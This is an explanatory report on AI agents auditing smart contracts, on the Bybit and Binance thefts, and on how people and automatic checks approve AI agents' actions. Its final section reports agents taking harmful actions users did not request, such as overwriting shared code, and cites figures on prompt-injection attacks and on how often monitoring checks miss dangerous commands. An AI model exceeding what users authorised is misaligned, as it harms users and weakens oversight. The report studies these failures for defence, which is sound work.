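| Detect | Read a project's code and report its flaws | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | Remove a flaw without breaking the contract | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Take the funds from a copy on an isolated test blockchain | 72% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

OpenAI explained that agents did best at exploiting flaws because the goal was explicit and they could keep trying until the funds were gone. When asked to detect flaws, they sometimes stopped after finding one. An agent has no comparable way to check whether it has found them all.

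The detection score counts only flaws that human auditors had already listed. OpenAI had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's other reports were real bugs or false alarms, so the test could show an agent matching the auditors but not outperforming them.

In March, OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models might have seen the answers in training, because most of the flaws came from public audits of 2024 and 2025 and the best models' training data ran to the middle or end of 2025. The firm's researchers then checked some of the newest audits and concluded that at least four flaws listed as high-severity were not real. One supposedly let a subtraction go below zero and wrap round to a huge number, but the contract's compiler makes any such transaction fail.

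Removing four flaws from 120 would change a score near 50% by less than two percentage points. That could reorder close competitors but wouldn't change the overall results much. All four came from code that OpenAI had added to the competition material from Tempo, a payments blockchain, so the error rate in the rest of the benchmark could be quite different. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI security tools, but its objections are specific enough for other auditors to check.

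Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first at detection, with 47.5%. They also collected 22 real attacks that happened after every tested model was released, so no model could have read about them in training. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of 20 such cases (65%).

A model that depended on memory should have done worse on the new attacks, so this result is some evidence against OpenZeppelin's first objection. But the comparison is imperfect, because each new case contained a single flaw that someone had already exploited, and such flaws may be easier to notice. The rankings also changed a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools came second on EVMbench but last of the eight set-ups tested on the new attacks. Most set-ups had only one run, so some of the change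 is probably due to chance.

Peng and colleagues recommend using AI for a first pass to find common bugs, followed by human auditors who understand the particular project and can reject false alarms. Six of the 22 attacks involved flaws that all or nearly all agents found, while four involved flaws that none found. This supports dividing the work by type of bug. They also cite as evidence EVMbench, where hints raised GPT-5.2's score on the exploit task from 62.5% to 95.8%. But whoever wrote the hints already knew the flaw, unlike an auditor starting on new code. Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, and Peng did the research as an intern there.

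The tests did not include auditors working with the agents, and an agent's first pass could mislead an auditor. In one EVMbench project, all 26 set-ups missed both flaws, and Opus 4.6 marked one of the affected parts as secure. An auditor who read that verdict first might check the part less carefully, much as radiologists missed more tumours on mammograms when the AI had not marked them.

### Newer models, and patches that break the contract

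These scores soon became outdated. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reported in April that the company's own product found 67% of the flaws. Gao and colleagues tested models available at the end of May and found that GPT-5.5 detected 65.8% without special help.

They then gave the agents access to 83 "skills", which are folders of instructions such as audit checklists and rules for spotting particular bugs. GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in each of the 40 audits, and its score rose to 80.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 opened none, so its small rise from 51.7% to 53.3% may well be chance. GPT-5.5's larger gain suggests that some of what expert auditors know can be written down once and reused by a model, without an expert present at each audit.

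GPT-5.5 with skills made 293 reports, of which 97 matched a listed flaw. The other 196 average about five per project. Some may be real bugs that the original auditors missed, but even if all were false alarms, checking five reports would probably take an auditor much less time than reading a whole project.

The memory problem is worse for these newer models because EVMbench was public before their release. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on flaws from real attacks, and it scored only 37.5% at detection. They gave the agents deployed contracts instead of prepared project files, and graded them on whether they named the faulty function and the type of flaw. The same model can therefore look like a good or a poor auditor, depending on the test cases and the grading method.

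Repairing the flaws was harder still. Huang and colleagues tested each patch by replaying the original attack and then some legitimate past transactions. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but they also let all the legitimate transactions through in only 23.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks but preserved the legitimate transactions in 1.1% of cases. A contract that refuses every transaction is safe from theft but useless to its owners, so someone has to specify what the contract must still do and test the patch against that as well as against the attack.

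### Dedaub's eight old audits

In November 2026, Mansouri published a comparison using newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Dedaub, the audit firm that ran the comparison, had AI agents examine the same code as eight audits it had already completed, without seeing the reports. Six projects used Solidity, the most common language for smart contracts, one used the Move language, and one ran on the TON blockchain. The projects ranged from a few hundred to more than 12,000 lines of code, and each audit had taken two to four people between four and 30 working days.

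The agents ranged from a leading model with one short prompt to pipelines that map the project, search several parts at once and try to prove each suspected bug. Another AI matched their reports to the auditors' reports. Dedaub then assessed each agent's ten most severe findings per project, and people reviewed every finding rated medium or above.

The auditors' reports contained 61 bugs rated medium severity or higher. Together, the agents found 32 of these and another 16 that the auditors had missed.

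| Severity | Found by auditors | Of these, also found by agents | Found only by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| All | 61 | 32 | 16 |

According to Mansouri, the medium bugs that agents missed tended to involve business logic, accounting or the project's own specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs are hard to find in software generally because the program violates an implicit rule about how it should work, but rarely fails in a way that automated tools detect. For example, a contract that pays 2% interest instead of 3% may run perfectly, and a reviewer has to know that the developers intended 3% to recognise the error. Human auditors can ask the developers, which may be an advantage, but firms could also give agents the specification and the developers'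 answers.

The programming language may explain some of the difference by severity. The agents found only nine of the 28 bugs (32%) in the Move project, compared with 23 of the 33 (70%) in the other seven projects. If many of the Move bugs were of medium severity, the agents' low score on medium bugs partly reflects their difficulty with Move.

The agents had improved quickly since Dedaub ran the same test in June. The median agent found 45% of the 22 serious bugs in the Solidity projects, up from 23%, and the agents together found 73%, up from 59%. On the Move project, agents had found only three bugs in June. A single prompt to the newest models beat the full pipelines of four months earlier.

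Pipelines still helped. The best found 60% of the Solidity bugs, compared with 45% for a plain model. The heaviest pipeline scored highest, but it cost about $756 per 10,000 lines, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt, and Dedaub had re-run it on only four projects. Even so, $756 is roughly a day's pay for one expert charging $100 an hour. When a single bug could empty a contract, the cost of running AI is not a good reason to leave it out.

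Mansouri concludes that AI cannot yet audit contracts on its own. Dedaub benefits from that conclusion because it sells audits by people, although it also published the 16 bugs its own auditors had missed. The test doesn't measure how well auditors do with AI, because the auditors and the agents worked separately. Each agent also ran only once. A single AI scan can be expected to find fewer bugs than the 48 in the table, which is the combined total for all the agents.

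### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

People found 61 serious bugs and agents found 48, with 32 in common, so together they found 77 different bugs. People found 79% of these and agents 62%. There may be other bugs that neither found, and the overlap can be used to estimate how many.

Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. Applied to the audits, the estimate is

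total bugs ≈ (found by people × found by agents) ÷ found by both

= 61 × 48 ÷ 32 ≈ 92

This leaves about 15 serious bugs that neither the auditors nor the agents found.

The method assumes that agents are equally likely to find a bug whether or not people found it. That is unlikely, because some bugs are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 60 easy bugs, which agents and people each find 90% of the time, and 60 hard ones, which they each find 10% of the time. Each group would find 60 bugs, with about 49 in common. The formula would give a total of 73, although there are 120. The easy bugs increase the overlap, which makes both groups look more thorough than they are.

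Dedaub's results show this pattern, since agents found most of the auditors' critical and high bugs but fewer than half of the medium ones. Estimating each severity separately gives 8 critical, 16.5 high and 75.4 medium bugs, or about 100 in total. About 23 of these would remain unfound, nearly all of them medium. Even 100 could be too low, because medium bugs also vary in how hard they are to find.

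Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. If auditors are especially good at finding business-logic bugs that agents miss, and agents are good at finding other kinds, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. Failing to match two reports of the same bug would have the same effect. On the other hand, Dedaub assessed only each agent's ten most severe findings per project, so the agents may have found more new bugs than it counted. The totals of 92 and 100 are therefore rough, but some serious bugs quite likely escaped both the auditors and the agents.

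The combined list is 26% longer than the auditors' own, which is a good argument for adding AI to an audit. But the auditors and agents made their lists separately. Auditors who see the AI's findings first might search less thoroughly and find fewer than 61. An audit could avoid this by keeping the AI's report hidden until the auditors have finished their own, as radiologists in the Swedish screening trial kept the AI's marks hidden until the end of their reading.

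Some firms begin with the AI instead. Least Authority's *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes agents that collected possible bugs in a shared table, which people then sorted and verified. Mansouri reports that AI has improved the coverage and efficiency of Dedaub's auditors. Trail of Bits says its auditors find 200 bugs a week with AI "on the right engagements". None of these accounts compares these results with those of auditors who worked on the same code without AI, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

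### Preparing for the Miden review

Trail of Bits, which found in 2023 that GPT-4 could not match its auditors, has also used AI agents to build tools for an audit before the auditors started looking for bugs. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm reviewed parts of Miden, a system that runs programs and produces mathematical proofs that they ran correctly. Miden's core library contains cryptographic routines in a new low-level language that had almost no programming tools. Instructions in this language take their inputs from the top of a stack of values and put the results back there. A line of code therefore doesn't name the values it uses, and the reader has to keep track of them.

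Miden's developers had not finished the code, so the auditors had six months to prepare. Within a few days, they had Claude build a working prototype of an editor extension for navigating the code and reading each routine's documentation. They then added notes showing what each instruction did to the stack. Agents later built a *decompiler*, which translates routines into a more readable form, and a *static analyser*, which checks for faults without running the program. They also wrote a model of the Miden machine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

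The auditors decided which tools would help and how reliable they had to be. Their most important decision was to have the decompiler translate a limited part of the language correctly and leave the rest untranslated. No decompiler could translate everything correctly, because some routines don't declare how many values they take or return, and this can be impossible to work out without running them. Leaving gaps was sensible because an auditor can see that a translation is missing and read the original, but may not notice that a translation is wrong.

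They also decided how to check the agents' work. Claude planned and wrote the decompiler, while OpenAI's Codex reviewed the code. After each new feature, agents translated a random set of routines and compared the results with the originals. Every error they found became a permanent test. The decompiler alone took more than 100 AI-written changes over several months.

The tools found real security problems, including an unchecked input that could have let someone forge signatures. The work in Lean produced 95 machine-checked proofs that routines in the core library behave correctly. A proof covers every input it applies to, whereas testing a routine on a million inputs can still miss one that fails.

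Proofs also make it easier to rely on an AI's work. Lean checks each step, so auditors don't have to trust the agent that wrote the proof. But auditors still need to check that the theorem describes what the routine is supposed to do, and that the Lean model behaves like the real machine.

AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. As proofs become easier to produce, experts will probably spend more of their time deciding what to prove.

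Experts can get such decisions wrong. The audit firm zkSecurity describes the first two known attacks on live systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a statement without revealing the data behind it. Both attacks happened in 2026, on systems where someone had failed to complete a setup step correctly. According to the firm, audits usually leave that step out of scope, although "a very simple prompt" detects the mistake. AI could therefore be useful for checking what auditors have chosen to ignore.

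An audit also covers only the version of the code that the auditors read. Axiom reports that a June 2026 revision introduced a critical bug into proof software used by the Starknet blockchain, despite an earlier audit and machine-checked proofs for part of the code. Axiom's AI auditor found the bug shortly afterwards, and no users' funds were at risk. Axiom has an interest in promoting its tool, but the case illustrates why a project might have a model re-read the code after every significant change. Each reading costs $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines, whereas having people re-read the code that often is usually too expensive.

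### When an AI auditor trusts its tools

A static analyser seems likely to help an AI auditor, but the AI may accept the analyser's mistakes. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They gave models the code with notes from an analyser, some true and some deliberately false. They ran 16,572 audits across 11 model set-ups.

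True notes improved accuracy by an estimated two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect of false notes depended on what they claimed. When a note falsely claimed that the code contained a necessary safety check, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly and often rose, because the model looked for the check and found it.

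The British mammogram readers showed much the same asymmetry between false alarms and missed cancers. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI therefore doesn't remove automation bias, and an AI that approves another tool's report may not be an independent check on it.

Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The best wording raised accuracy in the first set of tests but did not help on new functions. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes were wrong. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

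Liu and Gao tested single functions in ordinary software, so the effect may be larger or smaller in smart-contract audits. But the agents in those audits use similar tools, and 19 of the 83 skills that Gao and colleagues collected call for static analysis. The effect also makes the Miden auditors' decision to leave some routines untranslated look wiser, since both people and agents were going to read the decompiler's output.

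Shared tools also make it harder to estimate how many bugs remain. If an analyser wrongly reports that a check exists, both the auditors and the agents may miss the same bug, and the capture–recapture estimate will then be too low. A firm that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have at least one reviewer, human or AI, work without the other's tool reports.

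## Two exchange thefts: Bybit and Binance

A shared tool can also mislead the people who approve payments. In February 2025, three signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction that cost the firm about $1.5 billion, because all three relied on the same falsified web page. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, and most of it was gone before anyone could react. The FBI blamed both thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the Binance theft.

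Exchanges keep their customers' cryptocurrency in two kinds of wallet. *Hot wallets* are connected to the internet and pay out withdrawals all day. *Cold wallets* hold reserves and keep their keys offline, and people usually approve each transfer out of them. Bybit lost the contents of a cold wallet, while Binance's losses began in its hot wallets.

### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a multisig wallet made by Safe, a widely used provider. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer from this wallet to one used for daily payments. The signers looked at the request on Safe's web page and confirmed it on hardware wallets, devices that keep a private key offline and have their own screens.

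| Where to look | What was there |
|---|---|
| Safe's web page | The routine transfer, with the correct destination |
| The hardware device | Data from the real transaction, in a form that few people can interpret |
| The transaction itself | A change to the program that controlled the wallet |

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, wrote on X that day that all the signers had seen the correct address on a page at Safe's own URL. But the message they signed replaced the wallet's rules with the thieves' rules, which let the thieves empty the wallet without further approval from Bybit.

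The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it deceived only Bybit's signers. Other customers saw nothing wrong, so nobody outside Bybit could have warned the signers. The thieves didn't need a bug in Safe's contracts or a copy of any signer's key.

A hardware wallet is meant for this situation, in which the computer beside it shows false information. The Bybit signers' devices received the real transaction, but a signer learns little from a display they can't read. Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called *blind signing*. Although the signers were in the loop, they had no practical way to tell a good request from a bad one. A legitimate transfer would also have appeared as code or a long string of characters, so refusing everything unreadable would have blocked the exchange's ordinary business too.

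### Why three signatures counted as one

The protection from extra signers depends on how often a fraud deceives all of them at once. Let *m* be the chance that one signer misses an ordinary fraud, *n* the number of signers, and *s* the share of frauds that falsify the page they all use. If nobody catches a fraud of that kind, and the signers' other mistakes are independent, then

chance that everyone approves a fraud = s + (1 − s) × m^n

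Suppose each signer misses one ordinary fraud in ten, and one fraud in 20 falsifies the page the signers see. Three signers would then approve 5.1% of frauds, and six would approve 5.0%. Doubling the number of signers barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the falsified page.

If one of the three signers checks each transaction on equipment the thieves don't control, and still misses one in ten frauds of either kind, the share that all three approve falls to about 0.6%. One independent check therefore helps far more than three extra signatures. The real advantage is probably larger, because thieves who know that a wallet needs several signatures have good reason to attack whatever the signers share.

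### Making a transaction readable

*Clear signing* is the most direct answer to blind signing. The hardware device translates the transaction into words, such as "send 100 ether to this address" or "change the program that controls this wallet". This requires a description of what each contract's instructions mean. In 2024, the hardware wallet maker Ledger proposed ERC-7730, a common format for files that describe how wallets should display a contract's instructions.

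Adoption depends on many parties, because someone has to write and check a description for each contract, and each wallet has to support the format. Devices can easily describe simple payments and some popular contracts. Without a description, the signer may again have to approve data they can't read. A dishonest developer could also write a description that makes a harmful instruction look harmless.

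Even a correct description only helps if the signer reads it. Someone who has approved hundreds of honest transfers may only glance at the next one, much as people monitoring a reliable machine pay less attention over time. But a correct description at least gives an attentive signer a chance to notice a fraudulent transfer, whereas Bybit's signers had little to alert them.

### Checking it somewhere else

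A signer can also check the transaction on a second computer, usually by comparing hashes. A *hash* is a short string calculated from a message, and it changes completely if any part of the message changes. The signer enters the intended transfer into a separate program, which calculates its hash. The signer then compares that hash with the one shown on the hardware device. If the two differ, the web page has sent the device a different transaction.

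At Bybit, this check would have exposed the fraud without anyone having to understand the malicious transaction. But it works only if the signer enters the transaction they *mean* to send. If the second program instead fetches the pending transaction from the wallet provider, both hashes will come from the same fraudulent transaction and will match. Security researchers have published free programs for this check, but it takes time and discipline, because comparing long strings is tedious and almost every comparison will match.

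*Simulation* runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and reports what it would do. It is probably the most widespread of these designs, since popular consumer wallets such as MetaMask and Rabby show users the expected balance changes before they sign.

A list of balance changes would have shown no transfer at Bybit, because the approved transaction gave the thieves control of the wallet and they took the money afterwards. A signer expecting a transfer might have noticed that it was missing, but a better preview would also have reported that the wallet was about to get a new controlling program. The simulation also has to run on a system independent of the page that displays the payment request, since thieves who can falsify the request can falsify its preview too. Its result can still be wrong if a contract changes between the preview and the signature.

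### Refusing a transaction whoever signs it

Unlike all three designs, a rule inside the wallet doesn't rely on a person noticing something. Safe lets owners attach a *guard*, a contract that examines each transaction and blocks any that breaks its rules, even if enough people have signed. For instance, a guard could block a cold wallet from paying anyone except the exchange's own hot wallets and from replacing its own program. Rules like these would have stopped the Bybit theft despite all three signatures.

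An exchange sometimes has to change the rules, perhaps to add a new address or repair the guard itself. If the same three people can do this from the same web page, thieves can trick them into removing the guard first. A compulsory delay before any rule change would give others time to notice. A faulty guard could also lock owners out of their own money.

Guards are optional, and exchanges seldom publish how their staff approve large transfers, so adoption is hardest to judge where the most money is at stake. Consumers can see whether a wallet previews their payment, but an exchange's customers usually learn how it checks transfers only after something has gone wrong.

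### Five months of preparation at Binance

People at an exchange can't approve every payment from a hot wallet. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that exchanges authorise these payments "without a human in the loop" because customers want their money quickly. One Binance wallet had sent 18.9 million transactions. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken one person about 26 years of full-time work.

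Binance released a first report on the theft on 3 November. Most of the sequence below comes from The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| When | What the thieves did | What Binance did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool | Detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials |
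| September | Infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview | Its security software missed the infection |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems | No response reported |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 | Moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five hot wallets | Received an alert about large transfers and began investigating |
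| 29 October, 23:56 | Made the last unauthorised transfer | Finished revoking the thieves' permission over one wallet 14 minutes later |

The June response came too late to protect what the thieves had learned, although it looks like a success for the security team. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the thieves already knew what the engineer was responsible for and whom he worked with. A new computer and new passwords couldn't undo that. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, so its staff handled such incidents regularly and may have thought each one was finished once they had cleaned the machine.

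The thieves then used Binance's own *signing service*, the internal system that authorises wallet transactions. Binance said in its first statement, the *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. Keeping a key secret is a separate task from checking what it signs, and the checking failed at both exchanges. The thieves deceived people who held keys at Bybit, and at Binance they reached software that could get transactions signed.

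### Too fast to stop, and the wrong switch

Donnelly estimates that most of the money left in about twenty minutes. If "most" means at least half, Binance was losing more than $150 million a minute. In the five minutes a person might have taken to open the alert, rule out a false alarm and find the right colleague, about $800 million would have left.

The thefts went on for almost four hours, so speed was only part of the problem. Binance moved to suspend withdrawals, but the thieves had used the signing service to give themselves continuing permission over some assets outside the normal withdrawal system, so the suspension could not stop them from taking those assets. According to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, the company lost valuable time during the attack working out how to revoke these permissions.

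One of Binance's protections made this harder. Radar Digital reports that Binance had distributed the power to sign across several parts of its system, so no single key could cancel the permissions at once. Splitting a key makes it harder for one thief to steal, but it can also delay an urgent order. A firm can split its keys and still act quickly if it prepares and rehearses the order beforehand, which Binance apparently had not done for this kind of permission.

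Binance's staff were on the loop, and an automatic limit could have put them in the loop for unusual payments only. If a wallet could send no more than $50 million an hour to unfamiliar addresses without a person's approval, thieves could take up to $50 million in the first hour, and a slow response would cost far less than it did on 29 October. The limit would have to apply wherever money or control can leave the wallet, including when someone asks for continuing permission to take money from it. A limit on the withdrawal system alone would have left the same gap as Binance's suspension.

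Such limits also stop honest payments. Frightened customers tend to withdraw together, and halting withdrawals then may frighten them more. Bybit kept withdrawals open after its theft, while Binance suspended them. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reports that Binance announced their restoration on 26 November, four weeks after the attack.

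Binance said about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, though not yet returned. Two months after the Bybit theft, Zhou said only about 4% of the stolen funds were frozen. Part of the difference comes from the type of asset stolen. Some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer with that power. The share that can't be recovered, a term in the earlier formula for expected loss, depended much more on the type of asset than on how carefully anyone had approved the payments.

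### What is known about human approval

The Korea Times, Radar Digital, Constantin and Greig all describe Binance's report, but none mentions anyone approving or refusing any of the stolen transfers. They also don't say whether Binance required someone to approve transfers above a certain size, or whether the thieves got round such a rule. The closest detail comes from Reuters, whose unnamed source said that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets. That restricts who can reach the system, but doesn't show whether anyone checks what they do there.

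Donnelly's point about hot wallets is about exchanges in general, and he published it before the report came out, so it is not evidence that nobody at Binance had to approve very large payments.

Greig reports that Binance has since introduced "enhanced wallet-service risk controls", tighter controls on devices and more AI-based detection of unusual behaviour. These changes suggest that, 20 months after the Bybit theft, the largest exchange still needed to improve the rules that check a transaction regardless of who requests it. Better detection alone would have helped less, because Binance noticed the large transfers but couldn't stop them all.

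Readable displays and second devices would not obviously have helped either, because they assist a person who is about to sign, and according to published accounts a service did the signing. Simulation could work in that case if software checked the predicted effects against a set of rules and refused dangerous transactions without waiting for a person to read the results.

### The victim's AI tool

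Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that the only new element in the attack was an AI tool belonging to Binance. He argued that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

Much of the evidence supports him. Thieves have used fake job interviews and tampered downloads for years, and Greig writes that the tactics resemble dozens of other North Korean attacks over the past five years. But Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, and it rebuilt the tool afterwards. AI also played a less direct part in the first infection, because the engineer who installed the tampered program in June was trying to set up an AI coding assistant. Binance's enthusiasm for AI tools gave the thieves two openings, although an engineer could have picked up the same infection while installing almost any software.

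Segal's "only" is harder to defend, because Binance also named an "advanced transaction-authorisation method", meaning the continuing permissions that stayed active after withdrawals were suspended. These permissions were new enough that the company had no procedure ready for cancelling them. Unlike the AI tool, they also help explain why the theft lasted four hours.

The attackers didn't need AI, but they may still have used it. A model could have helped them write messages to the engineer or prepare their software, and the victim would have had little chance of finding out. According to Constantin, security experts have warned that such groups may be using AI in their thefts. Segal's argument works better as a claim about where defenders should look, since Binance can limit its own tools but can't control which models its attackers use.

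How much the tool mattered depends on what it could do. If it could run commands on colleagues' computers, the thieves may have used it to do the same, and the failure was to give an AI agent that much access without a check. If it only answered questions about Binance's systems, it may have saved them some searching, and an internal wiki might have been nearly as useful. This isn't clear from the news accounts. Binance has hired independent experts to review its findings, but Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that it will keep some technical details secret to avoid helping other attackers, so outsiders may never find out what the tool could do.

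## Approving the actions of AI agents

If Binance's internal AI tool could run commands on engineers' computers, it could have asked a person to approve each one first. Coding agents have long worked this way. The agent proposes a command or file change, and the software holds it until the user allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked before every file write and command. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) describe asking Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a failing test. It stopped for permission before running the tests, before editing the file and again before rerunning the tests.

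Each of these prompts is reasonable by itself, but a long task can produce hundreds. Unlike Bybit's signers, programmers can read what they are approving, but they have to keep reading, usually while trying to do other work.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Giri and Raina report 97.1% for Kiro over one week.

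Most requests are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so these approval rates don't prove that people are careless. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including some requests they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested how well people review AI agents' actions with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later group.

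Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion was most needed.

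The testers weren't risking their own code, and someone responsible for a company's database would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. Its evidence from real use also favours the automatic check but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

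The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safer, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. However, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the check, so the models' own resistance seems to explain most of the result. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

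### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People may keep supervising an AI agent after they stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users' behaviour changed with experience, before the company introduced its automatic check. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

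Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. In the terms used earlier, people move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

The extra interruptions could simply be replacing refusals. Users who approve each step can stop Claude by refusing a request, but without those prompts they can only interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if people intervened no more often overall. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

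Their reasons for interrupting suggest that they were paying attention. The most common reason was to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who wasn't following the work would not know that Claude lacked context. But these reasons mostly concern getting the work right, and the figures don't show how often an interruption prevented damage.

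An interruption also has to come in time. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* warns users of the company's agent that the stop button might not halt an action, and that anything that has already reached an outside system should be treated as complete. A programmer who notices a bad edit ten minutes later can usually restore the file, but cannot take back an email sent to a customer. Watching and interrupting an agent is therefore probably better supervision than approving every action when the agent edits files that are easy to restore. For emails and payments, it provides almost no supervision unless something else holds the action back.

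Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its business channel, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because such a requirement would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic would profit from the absence of this requirement, but its later experiment supports the argument. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would avoid most of the friction.

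### Asking less often

Prompting too often can leave people with less protection than prompting rarely. In Anthropic's August data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a design meant to solve it. They illustrate the design with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

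| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside a sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went to a second AI agent for review | 720 |
| Refused by the second agent | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

A *sandbox* is a closed-off area where the agent can edit the project's files but can't, for example, reach the internet. The sandbox removed the need to review 93% of the actions, which supports Willison's preference for limiting what agents can reach. The second agent then reduced the interruptions from 720 to three. In OpenAI's tests, this second agent refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

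Claude Code's automatic approval also depends on what an action could damage. Reading and searching files needs no review. Edits inside the project don't need it either, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Commands and anything that reaches outside the project go to the automatic check. The same idea works in an office if an agent saves emails as drafts and moves deleted files to a recycling bin.

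Products differ in when they *escalate*, or pass a decision to a person. Kiro blocks actions that its reviewing model judges unsafe and asks the user when the model can't decide. During a week of use inside Amazon, about 30% of actions went to the model and about 2% of those reached a person, which is roughly six in every 1,000 of all actions. Claude Code's check usually blocks a risky action and leaves Claude to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

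Kiro's approach refers actions to a person when the model is unsure, much as screening programmes give the riskiest mammograms a second reader. But this depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty, so a person may not be consulted if the model is confident but wrong that the user has agreed to an action. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed change to the code, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the shared version.

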